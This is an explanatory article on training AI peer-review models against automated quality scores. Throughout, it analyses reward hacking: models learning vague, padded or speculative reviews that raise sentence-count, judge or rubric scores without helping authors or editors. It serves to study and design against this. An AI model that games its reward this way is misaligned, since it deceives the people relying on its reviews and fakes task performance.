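# Training AI peer reviewers to maximise an automated quality score, and the risk of reward hacking

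## Peer review, automated scores and reward hacking

AI peer reviewers are language models that read a scientific paper and write a referee report. Developers usually build them by prompting a general-purpose model or by training a model on human-written reports. In *REMOR*, Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025) observed that most methods of grading a machine-written review need a human review for comparison, and that human reviews good enough to guide AI systems become scarce as those systems improve. They proposed instead turning the principles of a good review into an automated score and training a model against that score until its performance was "superhuman". The model they built wrote reviews that scored more than twice the human average.

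A higher automated score does not necessarily mean a better review. A program computes the score, but a review's value depends on what editors, authors and readers can do with it. Because training searches for whatever raises the score, it can do so without making reviews more useful. Researchers call this reward hacking, and they have studied it much more closely in other fields than in peer review.

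### What a review is for

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), in *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, defines peer review as the critical assessment of manuscripts by experts who are usually not on the journal's staff. Stephen (2022), in *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, describes the usual process. An editor checks that the manuscript suits the journal and then asks two or three experts to read it. The experts write comments for the authors, often anonymously, and advise the editor to accept or reject the manuscript. Taechoyotin and Acuna used training data from machine learning conferences, where peer review works in much the same way, with an "area chair" in the editor's place.

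A reviewer's report serves editors, authors and readers. Editors use it to decide whether to publish a paper, though ICMJE leaves them free to ignore the reviewers' recommendations. Authors use it to revise, and *The Peer Review Process* points out that even a rejected author can use the comments to improve the paper for the next journal. Readers rarely see the review but, as Aparisi Gómez and Sardanelli (2026) explain in *Peer review*, they rely on it to filter out work that lacks basic rigour.

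Reviewers, editors and doctors do not want quite the same things from peer review. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites a survey in which more than 200 reviewers ranked evaluating the risk of bias, and checking that the conclusions fit the results, as their most important duties. The 171 editors in the survey ranked both much lower. They wanted to know whether the reviewer recommended publication and whether the topic was important. *Do peer review models affect clinicians' trust in journals?* asked 178 junior doctors a similar question, and 85% chose checking that the research had been conducted correctly as an important purpose of review. Only 9% ranked helping the editor decide as most important. A review with a firm verdict and a paragraph on significance may therefore give the editor what they need but be nearly useless to the author. A single score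 for review quality has to weight these different uses, and the surveys suggest that no weighting will suit everybody.

Reviews also have no answer key. In mathematics a program can compare a model's final answer with the known one, and in programming it can run the code against tests. The obvious substitute for reviews is an expert's review of the same paper, and several automated measures count how much the two texts overlap. But two equally qualified reviewers may reach opposite conclusions about a manuscript, as Aparisi Gómez and Sardanelli note, so a mismatch does not show which review is wrong. Overlap measures also cannot reward a review for improving on the human reviewer's, and they give it a lower score for catching an error everyone else missed.

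Asking people to vote between reviews avoids that problem, but the resulting score measures what voters like. The voters in Taechoyotin and Acuna's data, for example, did not favour criticism, which guidelines for reviewers encourage. A score built from principles needs neither a reference review nor a vote, but someone has to translate words like "constructive" and "well-founded" into things a program can check, and most of the problems start in that translation.

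### From a score to a training signal

The simplest way to train a review model, meaning a language model that writes reviews, is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects pairs of papers and good reviews, and adjusts the model's weights to make each next word of the example review more probable. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?*, a survey of the field, say that SFT primarily teaches conventions of style and structure. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, argue that when a model learns by copying human reasoning, the human examples cap its performance. This gives developers who want superhuman reviews a reason to go beyond imitation.

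In reinforcement learning, the review model writes its own reviews instead of learning from example text, a program scores them, and training makes reviews like the high-scoring ones more likely. Taechoyotin and Acuna started with SFT and then used a variant of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically of similar size, to estimate the expected reward. GRPO replaces that network's estimate with the average score of several attempts at the same prompt.

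In a hypothetical training step, the review model receives a paper whose training and test data overlap, which invalidates the main result. The model writes four reviews, and a program scores each from 0 to 10, mostly by how many criticisms and suggestions it contains.

| Review | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a long list of criticisms and suggestions that would fit almost any paper | 9 | +5 | +1.67 |
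| B: a summary with two mild suggestions | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| C: praise, then a request for one more experiment | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |
| D: two sentences pointing out the overlap in the data | 1 | −3 | −1.00 |

The mean score is 4 and the standard deviation is 3. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the "advantage" in the last column. The update then makes the words of review A more probable for this paper and the words of B, C and D less probable, with the largest decrease for D. Every word in a review has the same advantage, so an insightful sentence in a low-scoring review becomes less probable along with the rest. The calculation uses only the scores, not the content of the reviews. If the same pattern holds over a thousand papers, the model will learn to write like A.

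Only a review's score relative to the others in its group matters. Scores of 4.05, 3.99, 3.99 and 3.97 produce exactly the same four advantages as the scores in the table. When the scores in a group are nearly equal, noise in the second decimal place can therefore affect the update as much as a real difference in quality would. If all four scores are equal, that paper does not push the model towards any of the reviews.

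GRPO limits how far the model moves in two ways. It clips the credit for an update once a review's probability has changed by more than a set proportion, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The drift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which shows how far one probability distribution departs from another. Settings vary widely. *DeepSeekMath* reports 64 outputs per question and a penalty weight of 0.04, while Guo and colleagues used 16 outputs and a weight of 0.001. Taechoyotin and Acuna sampled four reviews per paper, as in the example, and an average over four is a rough baseline.

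A developer can also optimise a score without changing the model's weights. One way is to rewrite the prompt, keep whichever version scores higher on average, and repeat. Another is best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n reviews of a paper and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Both are weaker than reinforcement learning because they can only select among reviews the unchanged model already has some chance of writing, but they still select for the score, along with any faults it has.

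### When the proxy and the goal part

The automated score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality of the review. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "reward hacking" for cases where optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true objective. One of its examples is universities that reject the most qualified applicants to look more selective and so raise their ratings. The idea is older than machine learning. It is known as Goodhart's law, commonly worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and people usually credit it to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart.

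Skalse and colleagues also define exactly when a proxy is hackable with respect to a true reward: there must be two policies (ways of behaving) such that the first scores higher than the second under the proxy but lower under the true reward. They illustrate this with a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. Suppose the owner rewards only cleaning the attic. Cleaning the attic alone then earns 1, and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0, though the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. Now suppose the owner rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen. This proxy is also incomplete, but it isn't hackable, because the robot can never earn strictly more by cleaning fewer rooms. Whether an incomplete proxy is hackable therefore depends on whether the things it leaves out can together outweigh something it rewards.

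*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their general result that, on a sufficiently rich set of policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies do exist, under a mild condition that the restatement adds. Training can adjust a review model's probabilities in any number of small ways, so the policies it can reach look closer to the rich set than to a finite one.

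This is a strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because a proxy fails it if a harmful trade exists anywhere, whether or not training would find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, offers a definition meant to capture realistic cases. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward for some reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy does worse on the true reward than the reference policy did. For reviewing, the test is whether the model that maximises the score writes worse reviews than the model the developer started from. In looser everyday use, reward hacking also covers padding that raises the score without improving the review, which is probably the more common worry with reviews.

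In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment on how the damage grows with optimisation. Measuring true quality at every stage would have required too many human judgements, so they used a large reward model (a network that rates responses) in place of people and called its ratings the "gold" score. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimised against the proxies, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

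The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain in gold score fits the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on, among other things, the size of the proxy and how much data it was trained on. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With illustrative values of α = 2 and β = 0.5, the best stopping point is d = 2, and by d = 4 the model is no better than at the start, even though its proxy score has kept rising. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, d(α − β log d). The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it with a run up to n = 60,000.

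If a proxy were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise of equal variance, each point gained on the proxy would add about half a point to the true score, which would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore infer that something beyond such noise caused the fall they observed. In their set-up, a KL penalty helped no more than stopping earlier would have, though they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

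Later work has mostly extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and varied the amount of data. The best attainable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, would raise it by only about 40%.

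None of these experiments involved peer reviews, and in the two gold-model studies the "true" score came from another model rather than from people. I would not apply their numbers to peer review. A score that counts sentences of different kinds may also fail differently from a learned reward model.

The shape of the curve is still the best available guide to what might happen. But unlike the experiments, peer review has no gold score to plot beside the proxy, so a developer who watches only the training reward sees only that it is rising.

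Reward hacking is also a risk when training models for other kinds of writing. Guo and colleagues used fixed rules to reward mathematics and code because they had seen models exploit learned reward models during large-scale training. They say it is hard to construct a dependable reward for writing. In the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, they used preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

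### Score, judge and model

A poor review can earn a high score for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. One reason is a flaw in the score itself. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two flaws in rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a text. A rubric may omit something essential. For example, if it checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France, a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Or a criterion may be so vague that a wrong answer satisfies it. A review rubric would have the first flaw if it rewarded suggestions without checking whether the paper already follows them. Scores without a rubric can also be flawed. One component of Taechoyotin and Acuna's score measures word overlap with the manuscript, and they note that a perfect mark would require an excessively long review.

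In other cases the rubric is sound, but the judge (the language model that decides whether a review meets each criterion) misapplies it. Suppose the rubric forbids false claims about the paper, and a review says an experiment is missing when it is in the appendix. A judge that overlooks the appendix will pass the review. Adding criteria would not fix this, because the rubric already contains the right one. The developer needs a better judge, or one with access to the whole paper.

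Either fault can raise a score without anyone intending to exploit it. A human reviewer who has never heard of the score may make a false claim and get credit for it, and if such cases are rare, the score may still rank human reviews sensibly. But the review model produces thousands of samples during training, and whenever one scores higher because of a gap in the rubric or a lapse by the judge, GRPO makes similar reviews more likely. A score can therefore agree well with experts on human-written reviews and still fail on the reviews that training against it produces.

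## Turning the principles of a good review into a score

### The written principles

Published advice on reviewing mostly agrees about what makes a review good. *Position on LLM-Assisted Peer Review* (Yun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) condenses the guidelines of several large AI conferences into five principles. Fidelity means reporting the paper's claims and results accurately, without overlooking anything the manuscript states. Clarity means using unambiguous language and specific evidence that a reader can check. Fairness means avoiding an emotional tone and any bias against researchers, institutions or fields. Proportionality means matching the strength of a criticism to the importance of the flaw, and constructiveness means giving authors practical suggestions. Yun and colleagues want language models to apply these principles when giving human reviewers feedback on their drafts. They criticise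 systems that generate reviews automatically, and did not intend the principles as a training reward.

The conferences' own guidelines go into more detail. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a reviewing service for computational linguistics, warns reviewers not to dismiss a result because it seems unsurprising or contradicts what they believed before. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, tested whether such guidelines help language models rate papers. They had three open-weight models rate 1,500 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, on a scale of 1 to 10, and compared the results with the average human ratings. Adding an official guideline to the prompt reduced the error in eight of nine comparisons. The guideline from NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, worked best, and cut one model's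 typical error from 3.06 points to 2.07. But when ChatGPT rewrote the same guideline as bullet-pointed instructions, that model's error went back up to 3.08. Although these models were rating papers rather than reviews, the wording chosen when turning a principle into a score can evidently matter as much as the principle itself.

Medical researchers have been trying to measure the quality of review reports for much longer. In *Development of ARCADIA*, Superchi, Hren and colleagues (2020) started from 24 earlier instruments, none of which defined quality. They defined it as the extent to which a report helps editors make an informed and unbiased decision and helps authors improve the manuscript. In their survey, 84% of editors and authors agreed with a slightly earlier wording. The resulting checklist, ARCADIA, has 14 items. Eleven are about whether the reviewer commented on a particular topic,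 such as the statistical methods or the study's limitations, and three are about whether the comments were clear, constructive and objective.

ARCADIA leaves out the item that survey respondents rated highest of 20 candidates, which was whether the reviewer knows and correctly understands the content of the manuscript. The committee dropped it because anyone using the checklist would need enough expertise to judge the reviewer's. An editor can therefore tick "yes" for a comment on the statistics without knowing whether the comment is right. The committee also merged thoroughness into an item that asks for clear and succinct comments, because some respondents pointed out that a reviewer of a very poor study may need to mention only one or two major flaws. Superchi and colleagues had not yet validated the checklist when they published it.

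Developers of review models also face the problem that the easiest things to check are seldom the most important. They have three main ways to turn the principles into a score: counting sentences of certain kinds, asking a judge to rate the whole review, and writing a rubric for each paper.

### Counting kinds of sentence

The method that needs the fewest resources scores a review without using the paper. *Relationship between journal impact factor and the thoroughness and helpfulness* (Severin, Strinzel et al., 2023) compares reviews from journals with higher and lower impact factors, a measure based on citations. The 10,000 reviews, from 1,644 biomedical journals, were too many to label by hand, so two of the researchers labelled 2,000 sentences and the team trained eight small language models, one for each category of content, to label the rest. Four categories describe thoroughness (methods,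 presentation, results and discussion, and importance) and four describe helpfulness (suggestions, examples, praise and criticism). A sentence can belong to several categories or to none. A review's aspect score for a category is the share of its sentences in that category.

The article gives two different sets of F1 scores for the classifiers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. One set ranges from 0.57 for criticism to 0.71 for examples and methods, and the other from 0.68 for praise to 0.88 for suggestions. On either set, the classifiers mislabel many individual sentences. Their totals were much more accurate. On 400 test sentences, the predicted share for each category was within about three percentage points of the human coding. Comparisons between groups of a thousand reviews depend on these totals, in which missed criticisms and false ones largely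 cancel out. A training reward has to score one review at a time, and the errors in a dozen sentences are much less likely to cancel.

Severin and colleagues treat more attention to methods as a sign of thoroughness, and they suggest that journals could use the classifiers to give reviewers feedback. But they never combine the categories into a measure of quality, and they warn that brief reviews are not necessarily superficial, since a very poor paper may not deserve a long one. Their results would also make a simple sum hard to defend, because whether reviews are better at journals with higher impact factors depends on which category one cares about. The share of sentences about methods rose from 40.4% in the journals with the lowest impact factors to 51.8% in those with the highest, while the share making suggestions fell from 36.9% to 30.3%.

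Taechoyotin and Acuna use the same eight categories in their reward, and one version weights them equally. Each category's share is the number of sentences with that label divided by the number of sentences in the review, so the shares add up to the average number of labels per sentence. The human reviews in their data average about 1.6 labels per sentence, out of a possible 8.

To see what this rewards, suppose two reviewers read a paper that presents a program for diagnosing a disease from scans. Some of the test scans also appear in the training data.

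Review A has ten sentences. In one of them, the reviewer points out that scans from 40 test patients are also in the training set, which inflates the reported accuracy. The classifiers attach 12 labels to the ten sentences, so the aspect scores sum to 1.2.

Review B has four sentences, all much like this one: "This interesting paper reports important results, but they are somewhat unclear and the authors should discuss them further." Each sentence contains praise, criticism, a suggestion, a mention of results and a claim of importance, which gives 20 labels over four sentences and a sum of 5.0.

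Review B would fit almost any paper, yet it scores more than four times as high as Review A, which found the fatal flaw. If Reviewer A explained the leak more fully by adding an eleventh sentence with one label, the score would fall from 1.2 to 1.18 (13 labels over 11 sentences). Any sentence with fewer labels than the review's current average lowers the score, however useful it is. Counting labels without dividing by length would remove that penalty, but then the longest review would usually score highest.

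Sentence classifiers are fast, give the same answer every time, and would detect a review that contains no criticism. But a classifier that sees only the review cannot measure fidelity, because it cannot distinguish true criticisms from false ones. It cannot measure proportionality either, because it counts a complaint about a typo and a complaint about leaked test data as one sentence of criticism each.

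### Asking a judge to rate the whole review

In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5 as a judge. They gave it a full manuscript and a single review, and told it to rate the quality of the review, not the paper. It scored understanding, coverage, evidence support, constructiveness and conciseness from 1 to 5 each, and the review overall from 1 to 7.

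A sentence classifier cannot measure two of these dimensions, evidence support and understanding. For evidence support, the judge is prompted to check whether objective arguments rest on the paper's content and are correct. Understanding is close to the item that ARCADIA's designers dropped. Scoring it assumes that the judge has expertise they could not expect of every checklist user, which may be reasonable for some papers and wrong for others.

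The prompt also describes each level of the overall mark. A 1 is for a very poor review, such as a generic one that would apply to any paper. Review B fits that description. A 7 is for an excellent review that helps the authors improve the paper in a non-trivial way, or one that contributes a unique piece of information crucial to the decision. Review A might earn a 7 for a single sentence, if the judge recognises what the leak means. The judge sets the overall mark separately instead of adding up the five dimensions, so a narrow but decisive review can in principle do well despite a low mark for coverage. However, nobody can see how the judge weighed one quality against another.

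A more practical problem is that the marks can bunch together. Fichtl and colleagues had GPT-5 write reviews of 50 ICLR submissions and then judge them. Its marks averaged 5.0 out of 5 on every dimension except conciseness, which averaged 4.0 even though the reviews averaged 3,447 words against 454 for the human ones. The standard deviation on every dimension was 0.0 to one decimal place, although the prompt had told the judge to distinguish clearly between strong and weak reviews and to avoid clustering most scores around the middle. The overall mark varied a little more, averaging 6.7 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.4, while human reviews averaged 3.5. GPT-5 may simply favour writing like its own, as the researchers acknowledge. Whatever the cause, marks like these are nearly useless as a reward, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group of equal scores.

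### Writing a rubric for each paper

Narrower questions are easier for a judge to answer. "Does the review give good evidence?" leaves a lot to interpretation, whereas "Does the review point out that test scans appear in the training data?" has a yes-or-no answer. The drawback is that somebody has to write new questions for every paper.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGrounder*, automated this step. They began with eight general criteria, drawn from conference guidelines and refined with feedback from experts:

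- whether the review describes the core contribution accurately
- whether it interprets the results correctly
- whether it discusses the paper's comparisons with other work
- whether its criticisms rest on evidence in the paper
- whether those criticisms are clear
- whether it covers all major aspects of the paper
- whether its tone is constructive
- whether it makes false or contradictory claims

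A language model then adapts each criterion to the paper, using the manuscript and a merged version of its human reviews. For a paper on compressing language models, for instance, the criterion on the core contribution requires a review to report the central claim that memory bandwidth, not computation, is the main bottleneck. A judge marks each of the first seven criteria 0, 1 or 2. For false claims, it gives 0 if there are none, −1 if they are mild and −2 if they are severe. The total is an unweighted sum, ranging from −2 to 14.

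An unweighted sum still implies a judgement about how much each criterion matters. A severe false claim loses two points, exactly as many as a courteous tone earns. Criteria with equal weights can also have very unequal influence. Li, Lu and colleagues scored 13 combinations of reviewing system and underlying model, and ten of them averaged more than 1.9 out of 2 for tone. On evidence-based criticism, 12 of the 13 averaged below 0.4, and the exception was their own system, ReviewGrounder, with 1.48. Evidence therefore affects the ranking a great deal and tone hardly at all. In training, the tone criterion would have almost no effect unless the model started being rude. ReviewGrounder's lead should also be discounted somewhat, because its final stage receives the eight general criteria as instructions, though it never sees the versions adapted to each paper.

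To check the automated score, experts rated ReviewGrounder's reviews of 120 papers against the general criteria. The experts' total scores correlated closely with the automated ones (Pearson 0.90; Spearman, which uses only the rank order, 0.79). This is encouraging, but all the reviews came from the same system.

*RubricReviewer* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much of a rubric has to be specific to the paper, although it uses its criteria to write reviews, not to grade them. The system draws up about 54 questions per paper and answers them one at a time. Forty are general questions that apply to every paper, distilled by the researchers from human reviews of ICLR submissions. The rest come from a search of related literature and from public reviews of the papers that the manuscript cites. The full set covered 80.5% of the questions that human reviewers had implicitly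 addressed. Without the 40 general questions, coverage fell to 25.1%. Removing either of the other two sources lowered coverage by less than two percentage points.

Human reviewers mostly raise the same topics from one paper to the next, and a fixed list can capture most of them. Matching their judgments on those topics is harder. The system reached the same verdict as the human reviewers on 61.4% of their questions, and the same verdict for overlapping reasons on only 38.4%. Although the human verdicts are not always right, a reward for touching on each of 40 standard topics would mostly measure the part of reviewing that a checklist can already supply, and Review B's author could earn it with 40 vague sentences.

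### The rubric formula

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics as a reward for training models to answer questions in medicine and science. Their method carries over to reviews with little change. A rubric can contain presence criteria, which a review meets by containing something, and absence criteria, which it meets by avoiding something. The score is

S = (P + N) / T

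where P is the total weight of the presence criteria that the review meets, N is the total weight of the absence criteria that it meets, and T is the total weight of all the criteria. If a developer writes absence criteria with negative weights, N and T use the weights without their minus signs. Gunjal and colleagues avoid minus signs by phrasing these items positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". They set the weights by hand: 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, their name for absence criteria.

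With these weights, an invented rubric for the paper on medical scans might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Review A | Review B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that test scans appear in the training data | 1.0 | met | not met |
| Explains that this inflates the reported accuracy | 0.7 | met | not met |
| Proposes a specific remedy, such as separating the data by patient | 0.7 | not met | not met |
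| Compares the program with the closest earlier method | 0.3 | not met | not met |
| Makes no false claim about the paper | 0.9 | met | met |

The weights add up to 3.6, so Review A scores (1.7 + 0.9) / 3.6 = 0.72 and Review B scores 0.9 / 3.6 = 0.25. The scores now rank the two reviews correctly. Review B gets 0.25 because it is too vague to contain any false claims, and a blank review would get the same score.

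This apparent defect makes no difference to GRPO. Giving a review 0.9 for avoiding false claims always produces a score 0.9 higher than taking away 0.9 for making them. GRPO standardises the scores for each paper, so neither this constant difference nor the division by T has any effect. These choices do matter to people who read the scores or average them over many papers. An average of 0.25 might mean that a model found a quarter of what it should have, or that it found nothing and made no claims.

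Review A's good result depends on the first two criteria, which the rubric's writer can include only if they know about the leak. Suppose the human reviewers and the model that wrote the rubric both missed it. The remaining weights would add up to 1.9, and both reviews would score 0.9 / 1.9, or 0.47. If the third criterion were also just "makes a suggestion", Review B would meet it and score 0.84, and the rubric would make the same mistake as the sentence classifiers.

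### Choosing the weights

Weights are the natural place to account for proportionality, which is missing from both the eight criteria in *ReviewGrounder* and the five dimensions in the prompt that Fichtl and colleagues used. A developer can make the fatal flaw worth more than the missing comparison. But many minor points can still outweigh the one that should decide whether the paper is accepted, because four optional items at 0.3 are together worth 1.2, more than a single essential item. Weights also reward a review for mentioning the flaw, not for giving it prominence, so Review A would earn the same credit if it raised the leak after thirty remarks about punctuation.

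The weights also determine when guessing raises the expected score. Suppose a review model suspects a leak. Under the invented rubric, raising it adds 1.7 points before division if the suspicion is correct and subtracts 0.9 if it is false. Speculating therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 0.9 / 2.6, or about 35%. An editor might well want a reviewer to be surer than that before making such an accusation. Worse, a yes-or-no absence criterion penalises false claims only once. A review that has already made one can make five more without losing more points, unless the developer grades the item by severity, as Li, Lu and colleagues do, or counts the false claims separately.

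There is little evidence on how much careful weighting helps. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model with their full rubrics, it scored 37.2% on a set of medical questions. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2%, and keeping only the essential items lowered it to 34.9%. The extra criteria seemed to help, but the weights and pitfalls did not. The researchers suggest that a language model struggles to write useful pitfalls because it has to anticipate how another model will fail. The test used only one small model, and removing the labels changed the score by less than two points, so it doesn't show that weights are unimportant. They probably matter more in reviewing, where a single flaw can invalidate a paper, than in a medical answer made up of several facts of similar importance.

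### One judge call or many

A developer must also decide how the judge applies the rubric. The judge can assess each criterion in a separate call and have a program compute the weighted sum, or it can read the whole rubric in one call and give the review a single mark. Gunjal and colleagues tried both and found that the single call did better overall, beating a judge with no rubric by up to 31% in relative terms on a medical benchmark. They found the fixed weighted sum easier to interpret and control, but sometimes brittle. Using the same generic list of criteria for every question did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

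Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada found similar evidence. They had a model turn human reviews into checklists of good and bad signs in a paper. When the three models had to add a point for each good sign and subtract one for each bad sign, their ratings were further from the human ones than when they used the checklist to guide an overall judgement. For one model, the typical error rose from 3.22 points to 4.42. This evidence against adding up criteria is weaker than it seems, because the checklists had no weights and the models were again rating papers. The error measure also penalises a score that is consistently too high or too low, which would not matter in GRPO.

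Scoring each criterion in a separate call costs far more. The ICLR submissions in the study by Fichtl and colleagues averaged about 15,000 words, including appendices. With four reviews per paper and eight criteria, the judge would have to read each paper 32 times in each round of training, or roughly 490,000 words, compared with four times if it made one call per review. A cheaper judge lowers the cost but makes more mistakes. *Rubrics as Rewards* used GPT-4o-mini as its judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested judges on medical and science questions by comparing them with the majority of a reference panel of judges. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority 76–82% of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model, agreed 92% of the time.

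The best argument for scoring each principle separately is that developers can see why the total rose during training. The separate scores show whether the model has started finding more flaws or has merely learned to add a suggestion to every paragraph. A single mark out of ten would rise in both cases, so developers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

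## Testing the score before training on it

Before training on a score, a developer can learn a good deal about it from existing human reviews, altered copies of them and some expert ratings. A failed test is almost enough on its own to reject the score for training, because if filler raises a review's score, training will reinforce filler.

Passing is weaker evidence, because the people who wrote the test reviews were not trying to raise the score. A score that counts sentences of certain kinds could agree with experts on thousands of real reviews and still rank the invented Review B, with its vague all-purpose sentences, above all of them.

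### Rewording a review

Rewriting a review in smoother English should not change its marks for depth or fairness if every judgement stays the same. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 674 human reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS submissions and 4,044 rewrites of them by language models, about six per review. Three graduate students checked 50 pairs of original and rewritten reviews, and in 94% of their annotations they judged that both versions would give an author essentially the same feedback.

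The researchers tested 29 measures from four sources. Seven were Taechoyotin and Acuna's aspect scores, excluding the one for presentation, which ought to respond to style. Nine came from ReviewEval, which rates depth of analysis and counts insights, and five from ScholarPeer, which compares a review with a human review of the same paper. The other eight came from *RottenReviews*, by Ebrahimi, Sadeghian and colleagues, and rate broad qualities such as fairness. GPT-5-mini did all the scoring, using the original prompts.

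For each measure, Amirshahi and colleagues subtracted the original's score from the rewrite's and ran two tests on the differences. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test detects a systematic shift in either direction. With this many pairs, it can also detect shifts too small to matter, so they added an equivalence test. A measure passes this second test only if the data show that its average shift is within 0.2 standard deviations of zero. Because a few of the 29 measures might fail by chance, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.05/29, or about 0.0017.

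Twenty-three measures shifted systematically. The other six passed the equivalence test. A selection shows the range:

| Measure | Scale | Average change after rewording | Change in standard deviations | Passed equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (RottenReviews) | 0–100 | +5.57 | +1.81 | no |
| Comprehensiveness (RottenReviews) | 0–5 | +0.38 | +1.26 | no |
| Overall depth (ReviewEval) | 0–1 | +0.058 | +0.39 | no |
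| Importance and relevance (aspect score) | 0–1 | +0.048 | +0.36 | no |
| Criticism (aspect score) | 0–1 | +0.017 | +0.10 | yes |
| Actionable insights (ReviewEval) | a count | −0.32 | −0.06 | yes |
| Analytical depth (ScholarPeer) | 1–10 | −1.19 | −1.52 | no |

The standardised changes are not quite comparable. The researchers averaged the RottenReviews scores over all the reviews of a paper, which shrinks the standard deviation and makes the change look larger. A noisy measure also passes the equivalence test more easily, because noise widens the range that counts as negligible. These problems are unlikely to explain the overall pattern, and a second judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash, gave the same classification for 24 of the 29 measures. Several of the researchers had also worked on RottenReviews, but all eight of its measures failed.

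The researchers had left out the measures of clarity and style, but smoother wording still raised the objectivity score by 0.37 on a five-point scale. It is difficult to see why it should make a review more objective. Even if a clearer review is a better one, a developer who wants to reward clarity can score it once, with its own weight. If clarity also raises the scores for comprehensiveness, objectivity, fairness and constructiveness, it is rewarded five times.

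ScholarPeer's marks went down after rewording. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that this is because the reworded review looks less like the human review it is compared with. If so, basing a score on comparison with human text makes it favour reviews that resemble that text instead of reviews that are polished.

The six measures that passed were the criticism, methods and results aspect scores, together with ReviewEval's two counts of insights and its actionability score. They mostly depend on things a judge can point to in the text, and the number of criticisms in a review depends little on how elegantly they are worded. In *Reliable Evaluation of AI Assisted Peer Review*, Arabzadeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore recommend breaking broad scores into concrete parts, though they add that good reviewing also takes synthesis and prioritisation. Anyone who plans to train on the score faces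 a trade-off, because counts are less sensitive to polished wording but can be gamed, as in Review B.

Polish also raised the aspect scores when they were added together. Their average changes sum to +0.13, compared with a total of about 1.6 for the human reviews in Taechoyotin and Acuna's data. The gain is modest, but GRPO magnifies small differences when the scores in a group are close. The influence of polish on training depends on how large its effect is relative to the spread in scores among reviews of the same paper by the same model, which a developer would have to measure separately.

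### Padding a review

Longer reviews often contain more, so a correlation between length and quality is not in itself a fault. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, separated length from content in a randomised trial at NeurIPS 2022. They lengthened ten reviews of ten different papers by hand, for example by repeating the summary in other sections, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the multiple-choice answers as text. This raised the average length from 268 words to 755 without adding useful information. Each of 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers (the conference's area chairs) then rated one version, assigned at random. They had the paper and knew its field but had not reviewed it, and nobody told them that the experiment was about length.

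The padded reviews averaged 4.29 on a seven-point scale and the originals 3.73. A randomly chosen rating of a padded review was higher than a randomly chosen rating of its original 64% of the time, with ties split evenly (95% confidence interval 60–69%), compared with the 50% expected if padding had no effect. Padding also raised scores on all four specific criteria, each rated on a five-point scale: coverage by 0.83, constructiveness by 0.37, substantiation by 0.31 and understanding by 0.25. Raters evidently took copying out the abstract as some sign of understanding the paper.

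Ten reviews is a small sample, and raters with something at stake might have read more carefully. The effect was smaller among meta-reviewers, who assess reviews as part of their job (0.39 points, against 0.58 for reviewers), but there were only 124 of them, so the difference may be due to chance.

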